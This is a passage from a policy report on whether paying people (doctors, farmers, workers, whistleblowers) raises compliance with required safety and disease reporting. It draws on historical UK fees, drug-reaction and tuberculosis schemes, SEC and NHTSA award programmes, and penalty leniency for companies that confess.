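None of these researchers combined a duty to report with a payment. Schmolke and Utikal tested the command and the rewards on separate groups, and the others imposed no duty. So these experiments don't show whether adding a reward to the command would have raised or lowered its 55% reporting rate. The researchers also didn't withdraw any reward to see whether reporting returned to its earlier level. A health department would want to know that before starting a fee that a later budget might cut.

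Researchers could easily adapt the Erlangen game to find out. Every group would play several rounds under the command. In the middle rounds, some groups would also receive a reward of three points, which is half the cost of reporting, and others a reward of ten. The last rounds would return to the command alone. A fall in reporting when the three-point reward began would suggest crowding out, and a failure to recover after it ended would suggest lasting damage. Some groups would never receive a reward and would serve as a control, because reporting might drift over time anyway. Schmolke and Utikal's participants earned about €9 each, so the study would be cheap.

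These experiments also do not test how organisations report, and this gap is harder to fill. Each participant decided alone whether to report and personally received any reward. In a hospital or an AI company, one person may notice an event, another may decide whether to report it, and the payment may go into an account that neither of them controls.

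## Schemes that paid for reports the law already required

Governments have paid doctors for compulsory reports since the nineteenth century. Unlike the laboratory experiments, these schemes added payment to a legal duty. But governments seldom set them up as experiments, so most of the evidence consists of complaints, official estimates and totals that other changes also affected.

### Half a crown a certificate

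The UK's *Infectious Disease (Notification) Act 1889* covered smallpox, cholera, diphtheria, scarlet fever, typhoid and several other diseases. A doctor who found a patient with one of them had to send a certificate to the district's medical officer of health, who was responsible for controlling infection there. The local authority supplied the forms free and paid the doctor 2s 6d (an eighth of a pound) for each private patient and 1s for each patient the doctor saw as medical officer of a public body. A court could fine a doctor up to 40s for failing to notify.

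The pre-existing duty rule did not apply because the fee came from a statute. The largest possible fine was 16 times the private fee, so the fee would have mattered more than the fine to a doctor who cared only about money, unless the courts fined doctors for more than one in 16 unreported cases.

The Act also required the patient's household to report the same case, but without a fee. The duty fell on the head of the family, or failing that a relative, whoever was looking after the patient, or the occupier of the building, and all of them risked the same fine as the doctor. *The Notification Act*, an editorial of 1897, complained that the authorities were not enforcing the householders' duty, and that some families went to unqualified healers purely to avoid notification. The doctors' fee may help explain why the system relied on them, but they could also recognise the diseases and had less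 reason to hide them.

The authorities had to pay for every certificate, and the editorial describes their complaints. They paid a doctor again when a second case of fever arose, and if a patient changed doctors, they paid both, since both had to notify. They wanted smaller fees and exceptions to the duty to notify. The editorial objected that the certificates were meant to show how far a disease had spread, and that the counts would become unreliable if they depended on the authorities whose work they helped to check.

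In London, the Act used money to encourage a second compulsory report. A medical officer who received a certificate had to send a copy to the managers of the metropolitan asylum district within 12 hours. The managers then repaid the fee the authority had paid the doctor, but only for certificates they had received.

Some officials thought the fee too high. Dr Newsholme, the medical officer of health for Brighton, wanted to pay everyone 1s. *Payment for Notification*, an editorial of 1898, proposed half a crown for everyone. It argued that the state was relying on a private doctor's skilled diagnosis and should pay for it as expert work. On this view the fee was ordinary professional pay, and it was not odd to attach it to a duty. The argument is much weaker for a duty-holder who needs no special skill to know that an event has happened.

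Other governments have paid similar fees. Under the Government of Western Australia's *Notification of Disease Regulations* (1953), as they stood in 2003, doctors received $2 for each compulsory notice unless they were on a government salary. That exception addresses the old objection to paying twice for the same work more fully than Britain's 1s fee for public posts did.

### What happened when Britain cut the fee and then ended it

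During the First World War, the UK Parliament's *Local Government (Emergency Provisions) Act 1916* (1916) reduced the fee for reporting private patients to "one shilling and no more". The cut was still in force in November 1920, when Sir William Whitla, a physician and MP, asked whether the government knew that the lower fee was "materially interfering" with notification throughout the United Kingdom. According to Hansard (1920), the record of parliamentary proceedings, the health minister, Christopher Addison, replied that the fee would return to 2s 6d once the war had formally ended, so the question did not arise.

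Whitla's question gave no figures, and his own profession was losing money from the cut. The war had also taken many doctors away from their usual patients. But the notification records could have tested the claim, because Parliament cut the fee only for private patients, and doctors in public posts had been receiving 1s all along. If the money mattered, notifications of private patients should have fallen relative to those of public patients.

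In 1940 Walter Elliot, then health minister, told MPs that new wartime rules required doctors to notify measles and whooping cough, and that 1s seemed an adequate fee given how many notifications were likely (Hansard (1940)). The City of Westminster's *Report of the Medical Officer of Health*, which cites regulations from 1952, still lists the 1889 fees of 2s 6d and 1s, despite more than 60 years of rising prices. The *Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984* later let the health secretary set the amount.

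The government abolished the fee, then £3.36, in England in April 2010. The Department of Health argued in its *Explanatory Memorandum to the Health Protection (Part 2A Orders) Regulations 2010* (2010) that providing information needed to protect public health was "an intrinsic part of the professional duty" of a doctor, who should therefore do it without payment. The repeal of the relevant part of the 1984 Act took effect in Wales in July.

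By the Department's figures, the fee also covered only about a sixth of the cost of a ten-minute notification, since ten minutes of a doctor's time cost £21. Doctors sent about 120,000 notifications a year between 1994 and 2006 and received around £400,000 a year in fees. Processing the payments cost another £120,000 to £360,000 a year, or 60p for every pound paid to doctors at the midpoint of that range.

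None of the 68 responses to the government's consultation objected to abolishing the fee. This isn't strong evidence that doctors didn't mind, because the government had mainly approached health service organisations, local authorities and laboratories.

We cannot tell from the English totals whether doctors notified less after the fee ended, because other rules changed too. The government abolished the fine for doctors at the same time and left enforcement to the General Medical Council, which can warn doctors or declare them unfit to practise. According to the Department of Health's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Health Protection (Notification) Regulations 2010* (2010), the new rules also changed the list of diseases and, six months later, required laboratories to notify the organisms they found. In the reporting condition, *R* fell to zero while *F* and *p* both changed by unknown amounts.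 The Department's estimate of future notifications allowed for extra diseases but not for any loss of reports from unpaid doctors. A better test would compare England with Northern Ireland, where the law still provided for a fee, using the same diseases before and after 2010.

The fee had not produced complete reporting. *Changes to the notification system will improve reporting* (2010), an editorial in The Practitioner five months after the change in England, observed that doctors reported few cases of notifiable diseases and often did not know about the duty or how to carry it out. A doctor who doesn't know about a duty is unlikely to know about the fee for it. The problem extends beyond Britain. *Private doctors' practices, knowledge, and attitude to reporting of communicable diseases*, a survey in Taiwan, summarises earlier research in which ignorance of the requirements was the most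 common reason for not reporting, ahead of too little reward or punishment.

The Department also had evidence that people reported without a fee or a duty. It estimated that doctors were already reporting 50% to 75% of cases of the diseases it was about to add to the list, partly because these diseases were rare and doctors regularly wanted expert advice about them. About 95% of health service laboratories were voluntarily reporting a wide range of organisms, mostly by extracting the data automatically from their computers. An authority that can make reporting useful to the reporter or nearly effortless may not need to pay for it.

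Legislators can also change the duty itself. In the Netherlands, doctors and others made 51.3% of notifications on time in 2008, the last year of an old law. By 2016–17, 82.3% arrived within one working day. *Timeliness of infectious disease reporting, the Netherlands, 2003 to 2017* credits the change in the law with reducing delay, although other things may have helped over those eight years. English doctors still have a duty to notify, and the UK Health Security Agency's *Changes to health protection notification regulations* (2025) announced a longer list of what must be reported from April 2025.

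### Lottery tickets for Swedish doctors

Swedish researchers came closest to a controlled trial of paying for legally required reports. Doctors in Sweden must report certain harmful reactions to medicines. In Finland, such reporting is entirely voluntary, which *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland* (Sandberg, Salminen and colleagues, 2022) calls the most notable difference from the other Nordic countries.

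The researchers wrote to every doctor in two counties about the purpose of reporting. The letter to one county also promised two lottery tickets for each report made in the next six months, but was otherwise the same. The tickets came with the feedback doctors normally got after reporting. The researchers compared each county's reports with those from the same period a year earlier.

| | County with lottery tickets | County without |
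| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports a year earlier (worked out from the published change) | About 36 | About 49 |
| Reports during the trial | 57 | 49 |
| Change | Up 59% | None |
| Share of suspected reactions that were serious | 40% | 32% |

The result is evidence against the idea that a small payment always reduces reporting that is already required. The share of serious reactions was higher in the county with the tickets, so the payment did not obviously attract trivial reports. The letter alone seems to have had no effect in the other county, which received it without the tickets.

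But the rise amounts to about 21 reports. If doctors report independently, a difference this large between the two counties' changes would arise by chance roughly one time in nine. The county with the tickets also started from a lower number, so some of the rise may have been a return to normal after a year with unusually few reports. And because the comparison involved only two counties, a single enthusiastic hospital department could account for much of the gap.

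The county gave out 114 tickets for about 21 extra reports, or more than five for each, because most went to doctors who would probably have reported anyway.

The researchers sent a questionnaire to doctors in the county with the tickets, and 80% of those who replied did not think a small payment would be a useful way to increase reporting. They may have underestimated how much money affects them, as people do in Feldman's work, or they may have been right about themselves. At most 57 doctors sent the 57 reports, so a payment could raise the total by 59% without affecting most of the county's doctors. An authority that asked doctors beforehand would probably have dropped the idea of paying them.

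Feely, Moriarty and O'Connor had already tried a similar idea in Ireland, reported in *Stimulating reporting of adverse drug reactions by using a fee* (1990). Their trial is relevant to mandatory reporting only if Irish doctors were legally required to report at the time.

Campaigns that offered no money have produced rises at least as large. In *Educational intervention to improve physician reporting of adverse drug reactions*, 38 primary care doctors sent 116 reports before training and 288 after it, an increase of 148%, although seven who had reported before the training sent none afterwards. *Increasing adverse drug reaction reporting* describes a trial that randomly chose one medical centre to receive posters, lectures, online lessons and reminders, while two others received none. The estimated odds of reporting were 74 times higher in the chosen centre (plausible range 21 to 260), but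 the effect faded as the study went on.

That fading matters for judging what happens when a payment stops. *The Role of an Interventional Program for Improving Pharmacovigilance* describes an unpaid campaign at a children's hospital, where reports rose dramatically but were back at their starting level after a year. Payment can't have caused that fall. If reports in the Swedish county had returned to about 36 after the tickets ended, the pattern would have been much the same. Only a fall to well below 36 would suggest that the tickets had weakened the doctors' sense of duty. The published Swedish result covers only the six months of the offer, so it doesn't show whether that happened.

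### Tuberculosis in India

India began paying for tuberculosis notifications that the law already required but most private doctors were not making. In May 2012 the government required every doctor, public or private, to notify the authorities of every tuberculosis patient, on paper or through a web portal called Nikshay. At first it could not punish doctors who didn't. *Mandatory TB notification in Mysore city, India* (Chadha, Nagaraja and colleagues, 2017) cites an official report from 2014 that put private notifications at about 30,000, or 3% of the total. In an earlier survey, 46% of patients were being treated outside the public system.

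Private providers can now receive 1,000 rupees ($11.43) for each patient, with one instalment paid at notification and another when treatment is complete. To receive the second, the provider has to keep track of the patient for months, so the health programme can learn whether the patient recovered. This requirement also gives providers a reason not to invent patients, because they would have to fake the treatment records too.

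*Tuberculosis notification in a private tertiary care teaching hospital in South India* (Siddaiah, Ahmed and colleagues, 2019) reports that the private share of notifications was 19% in 2017. It was 32% in 2021, when private providers notified about 0.6 million patients. The payment can explain at most part of this growth. The share had already risen from 3% to 19% by 2017, many doctors had still not heard of the money in 2018 and 2019, and in March 2018 the government introduced penalties for doctors, laboratories and pharmacies that failed to notify. To isolate the effect of the money, the government would need to give all districts the same training, reminders and penalties, but only some of them the payment.

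Records from one large private teaching hospital in Bengaluru suggest why paying doctors might miss the main problem. Siddaiah and colleagues found 3,820 patients who had been diagnosed with or treated for tuberculosis there in 2015 and 2016. The hospital had reported 885 of them (23.2%) to the authorities, even though it had its own tuberculosis centre, run with the national programme, and a health worker whose job included reporting cases. It reported 64.4% of patients who tested positive under the microscope, compared with 13.1% of the rest. Only 9.1% of children were reported.

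These gaps probably depended more on where a patient went in the building than on how dutiful the doctors were. A positive microscope result put the patient on a list that the centre's staff used, but they could easily miss someone who bought medicine at the hospital pharmacy. Siddaiah and colleagues recommended putting one person in charge of notification and linking the hospital's records to Nikshay. A doctor paid 500 rupees might have walked a referral over to the centre, but an automatic link would have caught the patient without anyone having to remember.

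Meundi and Richardus (2025), in *What ails tuberculosis notification from the private sector in urban India*, asked doctors about the cash incentive for notifying cases. Between January 2018 and July 2019, Meundi held eight group discussions with 52 specialists at three medical colleges in Bengaluru and interviewed about two dozen other private doctors and hospital administrators. Most did not know the incentive existed, and most did not think it would increase notifications.

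Some objected to the payment on principle. One general practitioner said that notifying was a doctor's duty, that "an order should be given, not incentives", and that the programme should give the 500 rupees to patients for food and medicine. A specialist in internal medicine predicted that people would send in two samples from the same patient and claim the payment twice. Others thought the payment might suit pharmacists or health workers but was too small to interest a doctor. One lung specialist would have preferred a plaque at a conference. Another doctor liked the idea of combining payment with enforcement, and several pointed out that nobody was enforcing the 2018 penalties.

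Doctors in Mysore had given similar answers in 2014, before they could have received the payment. Chadha and colleagues asked 155 private practitioners what would help them notify. None asked for money, while 28% wanted free medicine for their patients and 23% wanted training. Almost half thought the law should punish doctors who failed to notify, as the matching effect would predict for a duty. However, 40% of the doctors approached refused a detailed interview, and those who agreed may have been reluctant to ask a visiting social worker for cash.

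The opinions from Bengaluru have the same weakness, and the study there recruited volunteers partly through one another's recommendations. Meundi and Richardus also cite a study in Gujarat, where most doctors thought the sum was large enough to motivate them. Some hesitated because they feared that if they took the money, the programme's staff would feel entitled to give them more work. Critics of payment usually worry instead that it makes a duty look optional.

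The government's failure to pay was a more basic problem. One lung specialist in Bengaluru notified a patient's case, expecting the money, and had received nothing three months later. In Pune, only 17% of private practitioners got the money after notifying. An offer of 500 rupees would have been worth about 85 rupees, or roughly $1, to doctors who knew those odds. An unreliable payment could be worse than none, because doctors start thinking about the money and then resent not getting it. Participants in Berger and colleagues' study similarly thought that an award programme would discourage people whose cases were too small to qualify.

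Pune also had a dispute over who had earned the payment. Doctors sent patients to private laboratories for tests, and some laboratories reported the cases before the doctors could and collected the money. British authorities in the 1890s disliked paying two doctors for one patient. Paying only the first to report avoids this, but it can leave the doctor who suspected the disease unpaid and make colleagues compete for the money.

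Doctors' most common concern was patient confidentiality, which even a reliable payment would not have addressed. Patients feared the stigma of tuberculosis and did not want the government to have their names, and doctors felt obliged to protect their privacy. Well-educated patients in expensive hospitals objected most. A doctor might lose such a patient by notifying, and 500 rupees is unlikely to make up for that. Several doctors also wanted evidence that the programme acted on the reports, such as by tracing the people a patient might have infected, and complained that they never heard what had happened to patients they referred. As in the Afghan schools, expecting a report to lead to action may matter more than a small payment.

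### Farmers whose animals are sick, and staff who notice hazards

A notification usually takes a doctor a few minutes. Companies and farmers have far more to lose from reporting. A farmer who reports a serious infectious disease may see the government destroy the whole herd, so governments often pay compensation for the animals. This compensation is much larger than a doctor's fee, but most of it replaces what the farmer loses by reporting, so it mainly lowers *C* in the reporting condition.

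A government can use the terms of compensation to encourage prompt reports. Suppose it pays $1,000 for each healthy animal it destroys and nothing for sick ones. A farmer with 200 cattle who reports when five are sick receives $195,000. One who waits until 60 are sick receives $140,000, so the delay costs $55,000. The government also needs fewer inspectors than it would to enforce a fine, because farmers have to come forward to claim the money and must show that they qualify. But these terms do not affect a farmer who expects to hide the outbreak completely, for instance by selling the animals quickly.

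Generous compensation can also make farmers careless. A farmer who will receive the full value of a destroyed herd has less reason to quarantine new animals or keep visitors out. Gramig, Horan and Wolf (2009) analysed this problem for livestock disease. The farmer knows how careful the farm was before the outbreak and, once the disease arrives, whether the herd is infected, but the government cannot observe either directly. Raising the payment makes farmers more likely to report an infection but less likely to take care to prevent one. Paying a factory to report its own chemical spills creates the same difficulty, except that the farmer can lose the herd.

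Their analysis is theoretical, so it can't show how many more outbreaks farmers would report under a better scheme. It does suggest using a separate tool for each decision. A government could make compensation depend on basic precautions that an inspector can verify afterwards, such as keeping records of animal movements, and reduce it for late reporting. A farmer who had taken the precautions would then have a strong reason to report early. One who hadn't might still hide the disease, so some threat of discovery is still necessary.

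Companies face a similar problem with their own staff. US employers must record serious injuries at work, but they often learn of an injury or a near miss only if a worker mentions it. Some companies pay bonuses for periods without reported injuries. If each member of a 20-person crew gets $100 for a month with no reported injuries, a worker who reports a sprained wrist loses $100 and costs the other 19 a total of $1,900. The bonus may make people more careful, but it also pays them to keep quiet, and the number of recorded injuries will fall in either case.

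Bonuses for reporting hazards encourage workers to report, unlike bonuses for injury-free periods, which can discourage reporting. In a 2018 memorandum, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) told its officials that employers may always reward workers for reporting hazards or near misses. Employers may also pay bonuses for injury-free periods if they don't run the scheme in a way that discourages reporting. They can guard against this by, for example, also rewarding workers for identifying unsafe conditions. OSHA's position is a judgement about incentives, not a measurement of how many more hazards workers report when they are paid.

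Such a bonus goes to the worker who saw the hazard, not to a company that may have been negligent. The worker has usually caused no harm, and does not profit from a penalty and so is not tempted to let a breach grow. The weakness is that the employer controls the bonus. A manager who would rather not know about a hazard can refuse to pay or treat the report as trivial, and a worker who gets $50 for telling a manager has still not told the regulator. Staff may also learn to report whatever is easiest to find, such as a loose cable, unless the company pays more for serious hazards and shows that it has fixed them.

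## Awards for insiders and lighter penalties for companies

A bonus for reporting hazards usually brings information only to a manager, who may do nothing with it. An award programme pays insiders to take information to the regulator. A government can also reduce penalties for companies that report their own violations. The United States has tried both awards and reduced penalties.

### From tip to payment

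Suppose an accountant discovers that a listed company is hiding losses that it must disclose to investors. The accountant sends the SEC a tip and spends months helping its investigators understand the documents. If the case ends in sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC publishes a notice and the accountant applies for an award. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the award must be between 10% and 30% of the money collected. If the SEC orders the company to pay $20 million but collects only $5 million, the accountant receives between $500,000 and $1.5 million. The SEC pays awards from a fund of penalties collected from lawbreakers.

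The money goes to the person who exposed a company's failure to make a required disclosure, not to the company, as with NHTSA's award to Kim Gwang-ho.

The SEC presumes that an informant should get the full 30% if the award would be no more than $5 million and the informant has done nothing to reduce it. For larger awards, it considers how much the information mattered, how much the informant helped and whether they used the company's own reporting system. In fiscal 2025 it reduced eight awards because informants had waited unreasonably long to report, and four because they had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it.

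These reductions only partly remove the temptation to let a fraud grow past the $1 million minimum, because an award can't fall below 10%.

The SEC awarded whistleblowers far less money in fiscal 2025 than in fiscal 2024, as a comparison with its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) shows.

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tips received | 24,980 | About 27,000 |
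| Tips from the same two people | More than 14,000 | About 12,000 |
| Tips from everyone else | Fewer than 11,000 | About 15,000 |
| People who received awards | 47 | 48 |
| Total awards granted | More than $255 million | More than $60 million |
| Average award | About $5.4 million | About $1.3 million |

The law firm Outten & Golden (2026) connects the year's slowdown with a 17% cut in SEC staff and new enforcement priorities. But the SEC rewarded one more person than in 2024, so the total fell only because awards were smaller, and award size depends on the penalties in the cases that finish that year. The SEC paid out $170 million during fiscal 2025 because it was still paying awards from earlier years. Staff cuts may matter more later, because if the SEC brings fewer cases, it will have fewer penalties to share.

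Smaller awards don't seem to have deterred informants so far. Excluding the two people who send thousands of tips each, the number of tips rose by roughly a third. Few informants will receive anything, though. Most tips never lead to a case in which anyone could claim an award. In fiscal 2025, the SEC denied awards to 275 people, and only about one in seven of those who received a final decision got one.

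### Paying for a missing safety report

The US car-safety programme comes closest to paying insiders for exposing missing safety reports. Under the vehicle-safety award statute, employees and contractors of carmakers, parts suppliers and dealerships can claim awards for information about a breach of "any notification or reporting requirement". The breach must be likely to cause an unreasonable risk of death or serious injury, so information about a late form that endangers nobody does not qualify. The statute rules out awards for anyone who deliberately caused the breach, unless they were following the company's instructions.

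Kim Gwang-ho's case shows how such a report can benefit the public. Hyundai recalled vehicles in 2015, and Kim went to NHTSA in 2016, before Hyundai and Kia announced further recalls. According to CBS News (2021), these came about 18 months after the first recall and covered 1.2 million more vehicles with the same problem, including models the companies had originally said were unaffected. Kia denied the allegations but settled to avoid a long legal fight.

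Only part of the two companies' penalty was cash. NHTSA divided it as follows.

| | Hyundai | Kia | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cash paid at once | $54 million | $27 million | $81 million |
| Required spending on safety measures | $40 million | $16 million | $56 million |
| Due only if the company failed to meet certain conditions | $46 million | $27 million | $73 million |
| Total | $140 million | $70 million | $210 million |

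Only the cash counted towards Kim's award. If the safety spending had counted too, a 30% award would have been $41.1 million instead of $24.3 million. Kohn, Kohn and Colapinto, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, argued that leaving out such spending would let NHTSA manipulate the size of awards. In its final rule for the programme (Federal Register, 2024), NHTSA replied that it had not collected this money and that the spending helped companies comply with the law. Helping companies comply is a good reason to include safety spending in a settlement, but excluding that spending from awards means that an insider can't predict an award even from an accurate guess at the penalty.

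The programme has moved slowly. Congress created it in December 2015 and gave the Department of Transportation 18 months to write the rules, but NHTSA took nine years. After a change of president, NHTSA delayed enforcement until 20 March 2025, according to Foley & Lardner's *NHTSA Adopts Final Rule to Formalize its Whistleblower Program* (2025). In March 2026, NHTSA's *Whistleblower Program* page still listed only Kim's award.

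One award is not enough evidence to tell whether the programme has led to more reports. NHTSA paid Kim five years after he came forward, and he might have come forward without any prospect of money. Other carmakers may have reported defects sooner because they feared their own engineers would report them, but no one has measured this. An engineer deciding today whether to risk their career would know that the programme has made one very large award.

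### Do awards bring insiders forward?

Fraud cases provide more evidence, because the False Claims Act has paid informants for much longer. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed each fraud. In 152 cases, someone other than the company's management or board did so, such as an employee, a journalist or an auditor.

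Employees exposed 7 of the 17 health-care frauds in this group (41%), compared with 19 of the 135 frauds in other industries (14%). The government pays many health-care bills, so informants in that industry can often sue under the False Claims Act and claim a share of the recovery. The gap remained after Dyck and colleagues checked whether it arose from heavy regulation of health care or from companies having fewer layers of management, which makes fraud easier for staff to see. They also found no sign that awards attracted weak cases. In health care, 13 of the 30 shareholder suits ended in dismissal or a small settlement, compared with 272 of 471 elsewhere.

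Employees' share of exposures could also be higher in health care because other people exposed fewer frauds there. Short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, uncovered 22 frauds in other industries and none in health care. Excluding short sellers, employees still account for only 17% of exposures in the other industries. It is harder to rule out that nurses and doctors report more because patients may suffer. The health-care figure is also based on only seven employees, so the true effect of awards could be much smaller or larger than the gap suggests.

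Dyck and colleagues could study only frauds that had come to light and led to a shareholder lawsuit. They could not count employees who knew of a fraud and kept quiet, so their figures don't show how likely an employee is to report one. They also could not count frauds that companies stopped early or never committed for fear of informants.

Protection from retaliation seems to have achieved less. In 2002 Congress strengthened it for people who report corporate fraud, but the share of frauds exposed by employees then fell from 18% to 13%. The later period included only five employees, so the fall may mean little. Still, protecting someone's current job does not help much if the fraud bankrupts the employer or the rest of the industry refuses to hire them. Of the employees Dyck and colleagues could name, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their responsibilities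 change significantly.

People who have received awards tend to deny that money motivated them. Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010), in *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, interviewed 26 informants from False Claims Act cases that drug companies had settled. Some of the cases involved false reports to the government. The drug company King, for example, had submitted inaccurate price data and so paid the government smaller rebates than it owed. The informants received a median of $3 million after tax and legal fees, but all 26 said the prospect of money had not motivated them. Eleven cited integrity, seven public safety, seven justice and five protecting themselves from blame.

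Kesselheim and colleagues warn that interviewees may give answers that make them look good and may misremember why they acted. They interviewed only people whose cases the Justice Department had taken up and recovered money in. Anyone the idea of a bounty had put off reporting would also be missing, so the interviews can't show whether awards crowd out moral motives.

Even if these informants were right about themselves, the award may have mattered in other ways. Only six had set out to use the False Claims Act. Others went to a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work, or sued after encouragement from family or friends. Cases lasted 4.9 years on average, and a lawyer can afford to work on one for that long if the recovery may be large. The award also compensated people for the harm they suffered for reporting. Eighteen of the 22 insiders said their companies had pressured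 them, and only two still worked in the drug industry after the settlement. Most of the informants thought the money was small for the time they had spent and the damage to their careers.

Beri and Baker (2026) looked beyond fraud in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*. They drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries, and judged motives from interviews and press reports. At least 26 whistleblowers (87%) had a moral motive, 8 (27%) had a financial one and at least 10 (33%) had a grudge. Many had more than one motive. Money could have been the only motive in just one case, that of Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud from outside Madoff's firm.

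The 27% figure is a poor guide to how many people would respond to an award. Only four of the 30 used a legal route that could have led to a payment. Beri and Baker also counted people who hoped to gain from their own employer, such as an auditor who expected a reward for finding wrongdoing. They tried to correct for flattering accounts by comparing several sources and considering colleagues who had stayed silent. But their lists contain mostly famous people whose reports succeeded. The SEC keeps its informants' identities confidential, so someone who collected $2 million through a lawyer would be unlikely to appear on them.

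Awards may work mainly by deterring violations, which none of these studies could observe. According to Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?*, Philip Berger and Heemin Lee found that the SEC's award programme reduced the likelihood of financial fraud by 12% to 22%, depending on the method. They compared companies that the new awards exposed to informants with companies whose informants could already claim awards under state laws. This design handles selection better than counting known cases does, although researchers still have to estimate how much fraud goes undiscovered. Of all this evidence, it gives the strongest reason to think that awards change what companies do.

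### Telling the company or the regulator

Critics of awards fear that employees will stop telling their managers about problems and go straight to the regulator for the money. In 2014 the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervise British banks and financial markets, advised Parliament against awards partly for this reason. The two regulators also argued that there was "no empirical evidence" that incentives brought regulators more or better information, as Butler and colleagues note. This was a little too strong, because Dyck and colleagues had already published their comparison, though it concerned who exposed frauds and not the quality of tips to regulators.

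In *Environmental Governance and Whistleblower Rewards*, Iwasaki replies that most people care about others as well as themselves and will keep reporting problems internally. Iwasaki asked US adults to imagine discovering that their employer was selling cars that illegally emitted harmful gases. They could tell the company at once, or spend up to a month gathering evidence for the authorities. Among those who gave more weight to other people's interests, 61% said they would always tell the company, even if stopping the violation meant losing the chance of a reward, compared with 46% of those who put themselves first.

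These figures support Iwasaki less clearly than the argument suggests. They imply that enough money might persuade 39% of the more public-spirited group, and more than half of the other, to keep a problem from their employer while they prepared a claim. If the cars were dangerous as well as polluting, people could die during a month's delay. However, 73% of those who would not have gone to the authorities unpaid said they would for $200,000. All of these answers were to hypothetical questions in which an internal report would forfeit the reward.

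If an insider reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats them as having reported on the date of the internal report. A colleague who goes to the SEC in the meantime therefore doesn't get ahead of them. The SEC may also increase the award for using the internal system. These terms cost the regulator little and remove much of the financial reason to bypass a manager.

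Most informants in the existing research reported the problem to their employers. Among Kesselheim and colleagues' insiders, 18 of 22 first complained to a superior or filed an internal complaint, even though the False Claims Act did not require it. In Beri and Baker's cases, half of the first reports were internal, but at least 83% of the last reports were external. Neither study includes people whose companies fixed the problem after an internal report, because those cases never became public. The studies suggest that awards haven't ended internal reporting, but they can't show how many internal reports awards have prevented.

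NHTSA's programme is stricter than the SEC's about internal reporting. If a company has an internal reporting system that protects employees from retaliation, an insider who doesn't use it normally gets no award. There are exceptions for people who reasonably expect retaliation or reasonably believe that the company already knows about the problem, and NHTSA can waive the requirement for good cause. When NHTSA was drafting its rules, carmakers asked it to remove exceptions and whistleblowers' lawyers asked it to relax the requirement. It made no major change in either direction.

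Business groups want similar limits elsewhere. The Institute for Legal Reform's *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (2020) would cap awards at 10% for employees who sue without first using the company's system. It would also cap every award at $15 million. The institute estimates that the $15 million cap would have saved the government at least $674 million in the ten largest cases of the previous 25 years.

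Requiring people to report internally first can expose them. Some of Kesselheim and colleagues' informants had filed their lawsuits under seal, but employers could guess their identities from their earlier complaints. The SEC's approach seems better for safety reporting, because it encourages people to tell the company without making them reveal themselves to a manager they don't trust.

Britain has since moved towards awards, though not through the two regulators that rejected them. In 2023 the Competition and Markets Authority raised its maximum reward for information about cartels from £100,000 to £250,000. In November 2025 the tax authority began offering informants 15% to 30% of the extra tax it collects in cases worth at least £1.5 million. The worry about internal channels is weaker in these areas, since companies that fix prices together are unlikely to investigate themselves.

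### Lighter penalties for companies that confess

Awards make it riskier for a company to stay silent, and lighter penalties make it less damaging to report. The US Justice Department combined the two in August 2024, when it launched a pilot award programme for people who reported corporate crime. Under its policy, a company could expect to avoid prosecution if it reported the misconduct itself, cooperated, fixed the problem and gave up the profits from it. This applied even if an employee had already tipped off the department, provided that the company came forward within 120 days of receiving an internal report. For example, if an engineer complained to the compliance department on 1 March and to the Justice Department on 2 March, the company had until 29 June.

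The 120-day window gives managers a strong reason to investigate complaints quickly, because they can't tell whether the employee has also gone to the government. It also gives companies time to deal with their own problems, which critics say awards don't allow. But that may be too long when the misconduct is still endangering people, and a company could use most of the time to prepare its defence.

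The policy also required the company's disclosure to be voluntary, which excluded disclosures the law already required. This works much like the voluntariness requirement for informants. It stops a company from earning leniency by doing its duty, but it gives a company that has missed a reporting deadline little reason to confess. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, such a company will report only if the sanction for reporting late is smaller than the sanction it expects for staying silent.

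The Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy, which dates from 1995, reduces penalties for companies that report and correct their own violations. One part of a penalty reflects how serious the violation was, and another takes back what the company saved by breaking the law. A company that finds a violation through its own audits, reports it within 21 days and corrects it can avoid all of the part for seriousness. If it found the violation some other way, it can still avoid 75% of that part. So a company that faced $70,000 for seriousness and had saved $30,000 could pay only the $30,000, which would leave it with no gain from the violation.

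The policy doesn't cover violations that a company finds through monitoring the law already requires, but it does cover many missing reports. A factory that discovers in an audit that it never filed its annual report on toxic chemicals can confess and pay a smaller penalty. In a 2004 study, Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared violations that companies disclosed under the policy with those the agency found itself. The disclosed violations were typically minor and more often concerned reporting and record-keeping. This suggests that reducing penalties can recover missing paperwork, but it gives much less reason to expect companies to disclose serious hazards, where a confession may bring lawsuits and expensive repairs that the agency can't waive.

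In a 2008 paper, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied which companies disclose violations under the Audit Policy. They found that facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action against them. Immunity from prosecution for disclosed violations also made disclosure more likely. In terms of the earlier reporting condition, companies responded to both the risk of discovery and the lighter consequences of reporting.

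In 2011, Toffel and Short reported that companies that had confessed violations went on to comply better with the law and improve their environmental performance. Regulators had already begun inspecting these companies less, and they concluded that the reduction was justified. However, companies chose whether to confess, and some may have done so because new managers were already cleaning up. The comparison is good evidence that companies that confess are likely to improve, but weaker evidence that the lighter penalty caused the improvement.

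A 2010 study of factories subject to the Clean Air Act found that those that had promised to police themselves were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them closely, and if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Factories with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep it. If regulators inspected all companies that report their own violations less often, they would therefore be trusting some of the companies least likely to reform.

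## What AI laws require to be reported, and what is paid now

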